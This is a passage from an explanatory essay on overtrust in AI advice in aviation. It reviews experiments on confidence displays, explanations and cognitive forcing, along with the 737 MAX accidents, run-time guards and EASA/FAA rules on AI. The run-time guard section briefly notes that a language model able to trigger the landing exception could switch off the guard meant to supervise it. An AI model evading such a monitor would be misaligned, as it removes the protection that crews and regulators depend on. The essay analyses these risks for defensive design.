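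The form of the advice matters too. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icing. Nine had no aid, nine had one that described the condition, and nine had one that told them what to do. Either aid helped when its information was accurate. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the aid gave commands. A language model that answers "switch on the left centre-tank pump" is giving a command. Describing the state of the tanks instead would give the crew a chance to notice a mistake before acting.

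Confidence displays for language models have had weaker results. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw either one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the argument, uncertain words shaded red, or no uncertainty information. Participants could search the web or open links before answering.

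None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. Showing a figure for each step made them less likely to consult outside sources, apparently because they relied on the figures instead. Showing a single figure for the whole answer did not change how often people agreed with the model, but it lowered their confidence in their own answers.

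One possible reason is that a word's probability measures the model's choice of wording, and a model can be almost certain of the next word in a false sentence. The unshaded words may have looked verified. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty figures, since current models are often overconfident when wrong. Their result therefore shows the effect of ordinary figures, and better ones might help more. They also calculated and drew each type of uncertainty differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of detail.

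People also interpret confidence figures differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI tools for *When Should I Trust This?* Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had checked its own work: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

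Warren and colleagues tested several confidence and source indicators on 5,151 people. The indicators slightly changed participants' first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. This is reassuring for tasks where people soon learn whether an answer was correct, but a crew that selects a pump may never learn this and may be left with only its first impression.

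Ratings of such displays can also mislead designers. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports that people preferred and trusted answers in which colours marked how factual each phrase was, and found those answers easier to check. But people who find an answer easier to check may not catch more of its errors, and the word-shading experiment suggests that a popular display could simply increase agreement.

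An airline could reduce confusion by teaching every pilot the same meaning for the model's confidence figure, but it would still need a model whose figure falls when its answers get worse.

### Warnings from other models

If a model's own confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, other models can assess its answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used such assessments as part of its remedy. In the study, 72 physicians, all trained in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

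Half the physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The others also saw its accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Reviewers graded the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

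That is a useful gain for something physicians can take in at a glance. If it all came from the three altered cases, the gain was about 15 points on each. Planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points in the 2025 trial of a similar design, though the model and the physicians were different. The interval is wide enough that the true benefit could be very small. The treatment also combined the traffic light with the benchmark figure, so the trial cannot show whether the traffic light would have worked alone.

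A benchmark figure is the same for every case, so on its own it can at best improve calibration. Only the traffic light could help a physician judge which recommendations are more reliable, and only if the three rating models detect errors that the first model makes.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a light turns green only if three raters all approve the answer. The raters approve every right answer, and each misses an error 20% of the time. If they miss errors independently, all three miss a given error 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The light then turns green for all 900 right answers and about one wrong one.

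Now suppose that 30 of the 100 errors come from a misconception that all four models share. The raters approve all 30 and about one of the other 70. About one green light in 30 then accompanies a wrong answer, compared with about one in 1,100 if the raters' errors were independent. The crew would have a reason not to check the answers that most needed checking.

Models may share misconceptions. In the simulated engine fires on the Piper, three of four models wrongly closed the cowl flap. Three such models might all have given the mistake a green light. The physician trial was probably an easier test because the researchers planted the errors. A planted error in one model's answer is less likely to be shared by the other models than an error the first model produced itself.

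A rating is more independent if it comes from a different kind of source. A conventional program could compare the recommended pump with the fuel quantity in each tank, or a search program could retrieve the relevant page of the handbook. These checks cover fewer questions than a language model can, but its errors do not carry over to them.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation can expose an error if it contains a claim the reader can check. If a model recommends the left pump "because the left tank holds 800 kilograms", a pilot can look at the gauge. But when the explanation is that a warning has stayed lit after the fire went out, the pilot may have no quick way to test it, and it mainly makes the answer sound better.

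Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people often form a general impression of a system's competence instead of examining each explanation, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve this impression. This fits a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *PaperTrail* (2026), in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers whether the answers were right or wrong. Summaries of reasoning shown with answers to law-school logic problems similarly raised trust without improving performance.

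An explanation can be easy to follow yet have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the model's actual computation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give users unfounded confidence. Faithfulness matters most to an engineer looking for the cause of a fault. For a pilot deciding whether to press a switch, it may matter more that the explanation's claims about the aircraft can be checked against the instruments.

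Citing sources is more promising because it gives people evidence from outside the model. Warren and colleagues describe work in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on an answer, although they still accepted some wrong ones. But people often don't open the links, and an unread source can still make an answer seem credible. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also notes that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly.

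Making the evidence easier to inspect does not always change what people do. PaperTrail is an interface that links each claim in a model's answer about scientific papers to the evidence for it. In a test with 26 people, participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one (p = 0.015), but their reliance on it did not differ significantly (p = 0.313). With so few participants, the test could have missed a moderate change in reliance. The result is still a reason not to judge such an interface by questionnaires alone.

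In a cockpit, the most useful explanation would probably be short and name a reading that should be different if the advice is wrong. Showing the handbook passage beside the answer would also help, since the crew would have to stop to open a link.

### Judging first and waiting

If people accept advice because they have not thought about the problem, a designer can make them think about it before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues call such designs "cognitive forcing". They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In the rest, it failed to detect the ingredient, an error that an attentive person could notice.

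Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had to choose for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another group worked without AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row can be roughly calculated from the other two, because the AI was wrong on three of every twelve questions.

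| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Some methods force people to think about an AI's suggestion by making them choose an answer before seeing it, ask to see it, or wait for it. When the AI was wrong, these methods reduced how often people followed it from 64% to 48% and more than tripled their rate of correct answers. But they were still far less accurate than people who never saw the suggestion. The three methods did not differ significantly from each other.

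Overall accuracy barely changed, because forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong but lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. If following a wrong suggestion is as harmful as rejecting a right one, forcing reduces total harm only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If following a wrong suggestion is 100 times as harmful, that threshold falls to about 0.26%. Both thresholds are rough, because the 5-point loss is the difference between two estimates, and people might react differently to an AI that seldom failed.

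Cognitive forcing has other drawbacks. People found these designs more complex, and tended to give the lowest ratings to those that reduced overreliance most. If airline crews could choose their own settings, they would probably turn cognitive forcing off.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three other methods for language models. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered first without help, then received GPT-4o's advice, which was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again. One group saw a reminder to verify the advice, and another saw uncertain words in red. A third group received the model's argument without its final answer and had to work out the answer themselves. A control group saw the ordinary advice.

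Participants answered 36% of the logic questions correctly on their own and 46% after seeing the advice. They would have scored 62% if they had kept their own answer whenever it was right and followed the advice whenever that was right, so they made less than half of the possible gain. All of them had answered before seeing the advice, which shows that judging first still leaves a good deal of misplaced reliance.

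None of the three methods significantly improved final accuracy. On the logic questions, coloured words and hidden answers made people better at resisting bad advice. People also appeared to follow good advice less, but that change was not statistically significant. In the jar task, hiding the answer made people significantly more likely to ignore helpful advice, at least when the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance. It also made people take much longer. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had decided correctly, since in some conditions it rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they decided correctly.

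The plain reminder did best. It was the only method that significantly improved the balance between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice, though only on the logic questions. Participants saw it just four times in about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues doubt that it would keep working, because people learn to ignore a constant warning.

A crew that diagnoses a fault before seeing the model's answer practises diagnosis each time, which could slow the loss of skill that comes from always asking the model. None of these experiments measured this effect.

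### Practice with failures

Users of a reliable system see too few failures to learn from, but instructors can simulate as many as they want. The main evidence that this training helps is a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in which people who had seen a diagnostic aid fail during training checked it more than those who had not. The experiment was small and does not show how long the effect would last if people then saw no failures for years.

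Experiencing an automation failure seems to work better than being told about the danger. Professional crews trained about automation bias were no better at checking the automation than untrained crews, and 20 hours of instruction on language models did not protect the physicians in the 2025 trial. However, the tasks in these studies differed greatly, and no experiment has compared the two kinds of training on the same pilots.

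Practice can also teach the wrong failure rate. Suppose a system fails in one of every five simulator exercises but only once in 10,000 flights. A pilot who expected the simulator's rate in flight would distrust the system far too much and might switch it off when it was needed. Instructors therefore have to distinguish how often the system fails from how it fails, and simulators are better suited to teaching how it fails.

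Ventura and colleagues found some support for teaching people about specific weaknesses. They gave participants one of five introductions before asking them to judge an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. One group saw no examples, a second saw confident assessments, a third saw uncertain ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the assessment. Only the fifth introduction reliably affected how closely participants' ratings of individual cases matched the system's performance. Participants did not steadily improve just by judging 15 cases. The set of cases a person happened to see mattered considerably more than the introduction.

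The crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 lacked this kind of knowledge about their autothrottle. A simulator session in which a false height reading closed the throttles might have helped them more than general advice to watch the automation. But instructors can only rehearse failures that somebody has thought of, and the list of possible failures for a language model has no obvious end.

### Systems that respond to the user's trust

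Since people learn to ignore constant warnings, some researchers want a system to warn users only when they trust it too much or too little. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada propose detecting poorly calibrated trust from users' behavior and presenting a cue to correct it. According to the NDIA slides, every type of cue the two researchers tried in their 2020 experiment improved calibration compared with no cue.

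Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that makes this comparison continuously. It calculates

gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

with both estimates between 0 and 1. The estimate of trust depends mostly on whether the user accepts each answer, and partly on the user's ratings. If the gap is larger than a set threshold, such as 0.06 for legal work, the chatbot displays a warning: "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." If the gap is well below zero, it displays encouragement instead.

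Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. The fixed warning had little effect on its own. When the system detected overtrust and showed only this warning, the estimate of the user's trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. Estimated trust also did not change in 16 of the 25 cases where an observer had deliberately introduced a flaw into an answer.

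Correcting the answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust, mostly because the correction raised the estimate of the system's trustworthiness. The gap shrank even when the user's trust also rose. Ding and colleagues built the chatbot to find flaws in its design and do not claim that it improved anyone's trust.

The second half of the formula is the harder problem, because the system can't detect that a user trusts an answer too much without estimating how good the answer is. In this study, a hidden human observer supplied that estimate. The starting value was the model's score of 0.925 on a general test of knowledge, which was so high that every session was recorded as starting with undertrust, whatever the user thought. If software could detect its own bad answers, correcting or withholding them would be better than adjusting the user's trust.

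Detecting too little checking is more feasible, because it does not require knowing whether the current answer is right. A cockpit tablet could record how often a crew opens the handbook page on which a recommendation is based, much as Bahner and colleagues recorded which information people opened. The airline could compare this with the rate appropriate to the stakes and discuss any shortfall in the next training session.

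### What could work in the seconds available in flight

Some methods take too long to use when a crew must act within seconds. On flight 1951, a 30-second wait would have been longer than the roughly 24 seconds in which the speed went uncorrected before the stall warning. Pilots have five seconds to respond to TCAS. In either situation, if the crew were asked to make their own judgment first, read an explanation or compare sources, the delay would do more harm than the method could prevent.

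The most plausible methods for urgent situations are practice with failures and a simple confidence display. Practice happens before the flight and takes no time during it. A simple display takes a second or two to read, and pilots in the icing experiment used one successfully while flying an approach. A display would not have saved flight 1951, however, because the faulty altimeter did not flag its own reading as an error, so the autothrottle would have shown high confidence in a height of −8 feet. A comparison with the other altimeter could have exposed the fault.

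A fuel warning in cruise usually leaves the crew minutes to respond. The crew could record its own diagnosis, then compare it with the model's advice, shown beside the relevant handbook page, while a separate program checks the advice against the tank gauges. Each part has some experimental support or a clear rationale, but nobody has tested the combination with pilots, and a crew under pressure may skip the parts that take effort.

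Nobody has shown that any of these methods reduces accidents. The closest evidence is the stall results from McGuirl and Sarter's simulator study. Accidents are so rare that an ordinary trial could hardly detect a reduction. If a method halved an accident rate of one per million flights, researchers would need about 47 million flights with the method and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Each group would be roughly as large as a year of the world's airline traffic. Airlines could instead count more common events that precede accidents, such as approaches flown too slowly, but this assumes that fewer such events would mean fewer crashes.

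A benefit found in the laboratory could also shrink in service, because a confidence display or a traffic light is itself an automated aid. Pilots who find that its warnings are usually right may stop looking for the errors it misses, as the students with an automated aid did in 1999. People searched less for outside evidence when they were given step-by-step uncertainty figures, which may be an early sign of the same problem. An airline that adds such a display therefore has to find out how often it fails to warn, which is as hard to establish as it was for the original system.

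## How aviation decides what automation may control

A manufacturer that wants to fit a confidence display, or any other new equipment, to an airliner must first show a regulator, through analysis, tests or both, that the design meets the safety rules. Pilots' trust does not count as evidence, so the regulator can approve an autopilot that every pilot dislikes. It will reject an autopilot if the manufacturer can't show what happens when a sensor breaks, even if every pilot admires it.

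The worse a failure's effect, the rarer the failure must be, and the effect often depends on how the crew responds. If the nose starts to drop by itself, the failure is a nuisance when the pilots correct it within seconds, but it may kill everyone on board when they don't.

Suppose a failure happens f times per flight hour, would destroy the aircraft if the crew did nothing, and meets a correct response with probability r. Then

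accidents per flight hour = f × (1 − r)

The FAA accepts a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep the resulting accidents below one in a billion hours, r, the probability that the crew responds correctly, would have to be at least 0.9999. But manufacturers do not have to calculate r. If specialists judge that a crew could cope, the manufacturer may in effect assume that r is 1.

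### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines in redesigned housings, which tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing countered this partly with software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened when MCAS received a false reading of the angle of attack.

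On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. The airspeed and altitude shown on the captain's side differed from those on the first officer's. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted, so it did not activate until the crew retracted the flaps. It then moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds.

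The pilots brought the nose back up with the switches on their control wheels. That stopped MCAS, but it could act again after five seconds if the measured angle was still too high, and the faulty sensor kept supplying a high angle. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew fully countered every push except the last few, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

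A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and cut power to its motor with two switches on the centre console. When the captain restored power, the problem came back almost at once, so he cut the power again and the crew flew to their destination adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. This crew also appears to have cut the power to the stabiliser motor, but the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the flight data show the motor responding to the pilots' switches, which suggests that someone had restored the power. MCAS acted again five seconds later. All 157 people on board died.

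Boeing had classed unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it immediately with the ordinary controls, and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the column did not shake and no airspeed or altitude warnings appeared. Unlike the test pilots, the accident crews had to deal with several problems at once, with no indication of which mattered most.

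If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, it could not have used a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger that failure, because certification rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots' responses. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). The Board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers of all airliners to recheck assessments that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also wanted the FAA to develop both standards for displays that direct crews to the most urgent action and validated ways of testing assumptions about pilots' responses.

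Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The same kind of assumption had proved wrong on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. Boeing had judged that pilots would have enough warning to deal with a false height reading.

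The Board's explanation is plausible but partly inferred. The Board drew on three flights and earlier research into emergencies, but did not run the simulator test with and without the extra warnings. The stabiliser's stop-and-start movement may also have misled the crews. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds, paused when the pilots responded, and began again.

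Most crews also did not know that MCAS existed. According to the magazine Flying, Boeing left out specific training on it because it expected pilots to recognize a malfunction as a runaway stabilizer, which they already knew how to handle. But pilots cannot judge how far to trust a function they don't know exists, so the Lion Air crew, like passengers, could only trust the aircraft as a whole.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual describe the effects of a false angle reading and instruct pilots to leave the stabiliser's power off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian Airlines crash four months later suggests that a written warning was not enough. Boeing then changed the software so that MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, which makes safety depend much less on the crew's response.

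### Run-time guards

A run-time guard applies the same principle to software that engineers cannot fully verify. A complex controller, which could be a language model, proposes each action. The guard's monitor calculates where that action would take the aircraft and compares the result with fixed limits. If the aircraft would break a limit, the monitor disconnects the complex controller and the guard's backup controller flies the aircraft to a safe state. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers, which can all be simple enough for conventional methods.

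Suppose the limit is 1,000 feet above the ground. The monitor can't wait until the aircraft reaches 1,000 feet, because a descending aircraft takes time to level off. It has to act at

floor + v × t + v² ÷ 2a + m

where v is the rate of descent, t the delay before the backup takes effect, a the upward acceleration in the recovery, and m a margin for measurement error. Let t be two seconds, a be 8 feet per second squared (a gentle pull of a quarter g) and m be 50 feet. An aircraft descending at 3,000 feet per minute, or 50 feet per second, loses 100 feet during the delay and another 156 while levelling off. The monitor therefore has to act at about 1,306 feet. At 6,000 feet per minute it has to act at 1,875 feet, because the distance needed to level off grows with the square of the speed.

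If a language model mishears a controller and selects 800 feet instead of 8,000, a monitor could reject the command immediately because 800 is below the floor. The height calculation matters when no single command looks wrong, such as when the model repeatedly commands a slightly steeper descent. Neither check requires information about the model's reasoning, its stated confidence or how much the crew trusts it.

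The guard also makes high reliability easier to demonstrate. If the model would take the aircraft below the floor once in 1,000 hours and the guard fails in one activation in a million, the aircraft goes below the floor once in a billion hours. Testers would need about 3 million simulated descents without a failure to support the guard's figure, and each descent takes seconds. Testing the model alone to the once-in-a-billion-hours standard would take 3 billion hours of operation.

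As with the two pumps that might share a power supply, this multiplication is valid only if the model and the guard fail independently. If both use the same altimeter and it reads 500 feet too high, the model may descend too far and the guard will act 500 feet too low.

There is some practical evidence that guards work. In the drone tests by Ramos Silva and Burke, a guard of this kind kept every aircraft inside its permitted zone. Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a similar system on F-16 fighters to roll the aircraft upright and pull up when it is about to hit the ground. In this case, the complex controller that the guard overrides is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness.

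A guard catches only violations of its limits. If it only keeps the aircraft above 1,000 feet, a model can still select the wrong fuel pump, fly to the wrong airport or waste fuel on a long detour. Engineers must also write an exception for landing, because every landing takes the aircraft below 1,000 feet. If the model can activate the exception by signaling that it is landing, it can switch off the guard. A better exception would require independent evidence that the aircraft is lined up with a runway.

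The backup also needs a safe state to reach. It cannot climb away from the ground if both engines have stopped, and levelling off could put the aircraft in another's path. Engineers must decide beforehand whether the altitude floor or a collision warning takes priority.

A guard with enough authority to prevent a crash can also cause one. Boeing designed MCAS to improve handling, not to supervise another controller, but it worked like a guard. It compared a measured angle with a threshold and then moved a control surface against the pilots' wishes. The software's simplicity did not help when the measured angle was wrong.

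### Automatic landing

Regulators have let automatic systems land airliners in fog for decades because the task is narrow. Manufacturers simulate many landings with different winds, weights and errors in the radio beams that guide the aircraft, then make real landings to check that the simulation is accurate. Regulators permit these landings only on suitable runways, in winds within stated limits and with trained crews. If the crosswind exceeds its limit, the pilots must land by hand or divert to another airport.

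For landings in the poorest visibility, manufacturers also make the system "fail-operational", with duplicate computers and sensors that let it complete the landing after a single failure below a set height. The safety case then does not depend on a pilot taking over at fifty feet, when a takeover is least likely to succeed. Boeing's assessment of MCAS, by contrast, relied on a quick human response.

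Garmin Autoland has a broader task, since it also chooses the airport and the route. Its one recorded use in a real emergency was in December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system switched itself on, announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. News reports repeated the announcement, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, then explained that the two pilots on board had put on oxygen masks, remained conscious, and chosen to leave the system on.

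The landing is still good evidence that the system can cope with a real emergency. But the pilots could have intervened, so on this flight Autoland was supervised automation, not the rescuer of helpless passengers. Like the Tupolev's pilots with TCAS, the pilots had no experience of the system in a real emergency to guide their trust.

### European and American rules on AI

For systems that learn from data, regulators are still writing the rules. EASA sorts them by how the work is divided between the system and people:

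| EASA level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Have no direct contact with it |
| 1 | Helps people take in information or choose | Make the decisions |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically | Oversee it and can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no intervention | Watch remotely, or are absent |

A language model that recommends switching on a fuel pump would be at Level 1, and one that switches the pump on while the crew watches would be at Level 2.

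In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that should maintain the current level of safety. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the rules cover Levels 1 and 2 and machine learning, but leave generative AI, including language models, for later. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would not let certified systems continue learning in service. Developers would instead train an improved version on the ground and submit it as a controlled change.

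The public comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Drafts can affect certification before they become law, however. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA said it was already applying its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design.

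The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act requires human oversight to match a system's risks and level of autonomy. It also requires developers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In aviation, these requirements take effect through EASA's own rules. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since training about automation bias did not help the professional crews studied.

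In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust AI systems too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. EASA has also moved overreliance from the ethics assessment in its guidance to human factors, the part that deals with how people use equipment, according to November 2025 slides by its representative in Southeast Asia (Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). This change is sensible because designers can test for overreliance on a display, much as McGuirl and Sarter did in their icing simulator.

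EASA also wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on a system. Suppose an airline uses an AI tool to set inspection dates for its aircraft. If engineers independently verify every date, the tool may need no formal approval. If they use the dates without verifying them, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk. The rule is reasonable in principle, but it again assumes that people will keep checking carefully. Engineers who find no errors for two years may begin to check less thoroughly, and the airline would then be relying on a tool that nobody approved for that use. If a conventional program verified the dates instead, its checks would not become less thorough over time.

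EASA published a broader concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026). It also adds symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Consultation closed on 12 August. The paper is guidance for future rules and does not permit anyone to fly such a system.

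An unsigned summary of its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, a separate automated system replaces the human supervisor. Remote oversight depends on the system detecting its own failures, which the left altimeter on flight 1951 did not do. Delegated oversight resembles a run-time guard but could be much harder to verify. A run-time guard can enforce a limit that engineers write down, such as a minimum altitude, but a system that replaces a good human supervisor would also have to detect problems that nobody specified.

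According to the same summary, the concept paper cautiously allows for ready-made language models, within strict limits on how critical their function may be. It also proposes letting EASA lower the required level of assurance by one step if a developer shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

Developers also have to state the conditions in which their system will work and show that they have left no dangerous gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA suggests dividing those conditions into small boxes and checking each one, and calls this a significant engineering hurdle. For example, if a camera system that finds runways depends on ten conditions, such as visibility, distance and the angle of the sun, and its developers divide each into ten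 bands, they get 10 billion boxes. To show a failure rate below 1% in every box, they would need 300 pictures per box without a failure, or 3 trillion in all. In practice they would have to argue that the system performs similarly in neighbouring boxes. The developers of a language model would struggle even to list the conditions, since a crew can ask it anything.

Pilots' organisations want firmer limits. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), from the European and international pilots' associations, calls for calibrated trust and for people to keep full control. In Halldale, the European association cautions against giving AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations.

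The FAA has taken a less formal approach. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety set no binding requirements and proposed working within the existing certification system, starting with lower-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. It distinguished AI that has finished learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn, which needs a different kind of assurance. It also warned against treating AI as a person, because designers and users remain responsible for what it does. Under existing certification, an American manufacturer must still meet the same safety rules for a learned system as for any other, including the assumptions about crews that the NTSB criticised.

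Some of the FAA's current work on automated aircraft is about how they will operate alongside other aircraft. The World Economic Forum reports that the agency has selected eight partners for a trial programme for electric air taxis and is running simulations with human participants to study how these aircraft could share airspace and airports with conventional ones. The simulations can show how people respond to the new traffic, but not how often an aircraft's software fails.

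### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider letting one pilot fly an airliner alone in cruise while the other sleeps. Long flights now often carry three or four pilots so that some can rest, and the change would reduce that number. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the study's interviews, a large survey and two experiments in Airbus simulators.

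Pilots may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes. EASA's guidance then gives them 20 minutes to wake up fully before they take control. Under the proposal, one pilot would fly alone with the autopilot on for two to two and a half hours at a time. If a serious fault or bad weather arose, that period would end, and the sleeping pilot would have to return when the flight was already in difficulty.

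Crews in one experiment found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest, partly because the returning pilot had just woken and had missed so much of the flight. Most participants in the other experiment struggled to keep to the required recovery period. Several considered a fixed period unrealistic in an emergency, especially when the sleeping pilot was the captain. The experiments found no effect of sleepiness on how crews handled an interrupted rest, but earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, during which an airliner covers about 500 kilometres.

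The sleepiness experiment had few participants, so the absence of an effect is weak evidence that none exists. Rutten and colleagues also could not estimate how well some of the safety equipment would work, because manufacturers had not given them details of the systems that would help a returning pilot catch up.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. The main concerns were fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks, physiological needs such as going to the toilet, and detecting that a pilot had become incapacitated. In certification, whoever proposes a change has to show that it is safe, so missing evidence was enough to stop this one, even though EASA had not quantified any added danger. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) accordingly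 described the outcome as a pause.

The concern about cross-checks is compatible with the experiments by Mosier and Skitka, in which two pilots caught no more automation errors than one. Those experiments tested a particular kind of error, and a second pilot does much more than look for it. The second pilot can fly if the first collapses and can share the work when several warnings sound at once. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's copilot twice pointed out the correct instruction, although the captain did not act on it.

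EASA now plans to develop a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor whether pilots are alert. It wants proof that these systems help in normal two-pilot flights before it considers anything further. Those flights would produce years of service data with a second pilot still there to catch mistakes. However, the data could not directly show how a pilot flying alone would use the same equipment, so a later safety case would again have to include an assumption about what that pilot would do.

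## Should systems that people overtrust control aircraft?

A regulator would not have to assume anything about a lone pilot's behaviour if the aircraft were safe without one. No language model has come near that standard, and the case against letting one control an aircraft has four premises:

1. A system should control a function whose failure can kill many people only if someone has shown that its failure rate is low enough.
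2. Nobody has shown this for a language model in flight.
3. People's trust in language models is no evidence that they are reliable enough.
4. A human supervisor does not reliably make up the shortfall.

Language models should therefore not have this kind of control now.

The need for evidence and the lack of it are enough to support that conclusion. The premises about trust and supervision rule out treating millions of people's daily reliance on these models, or the presence of a watching pilot, as a substitute for evidence. The argument holds only while the evidence is missing.

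### The human crew as the standard

Pilots crash aircraft too, and captains don't have to prove a failure rate below one in a billion hours. A fairer rule might let a system fly as soon as it would kill fewer people than the crew it replaced. The principle is sound, since excluding a safer system would lead to more deaths.

Comparing the safety of human crews and automated systems is difficult. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), notes that analyses of accident data implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents. It puts the chance of a fatal accident on a commercial jet flight at about one in 5 million. If the 80% holds for fatal accidents, crews' errors contribute to about 0.16 fatal accidents per million flights. A flawless machine might seem able to prevent all of these.

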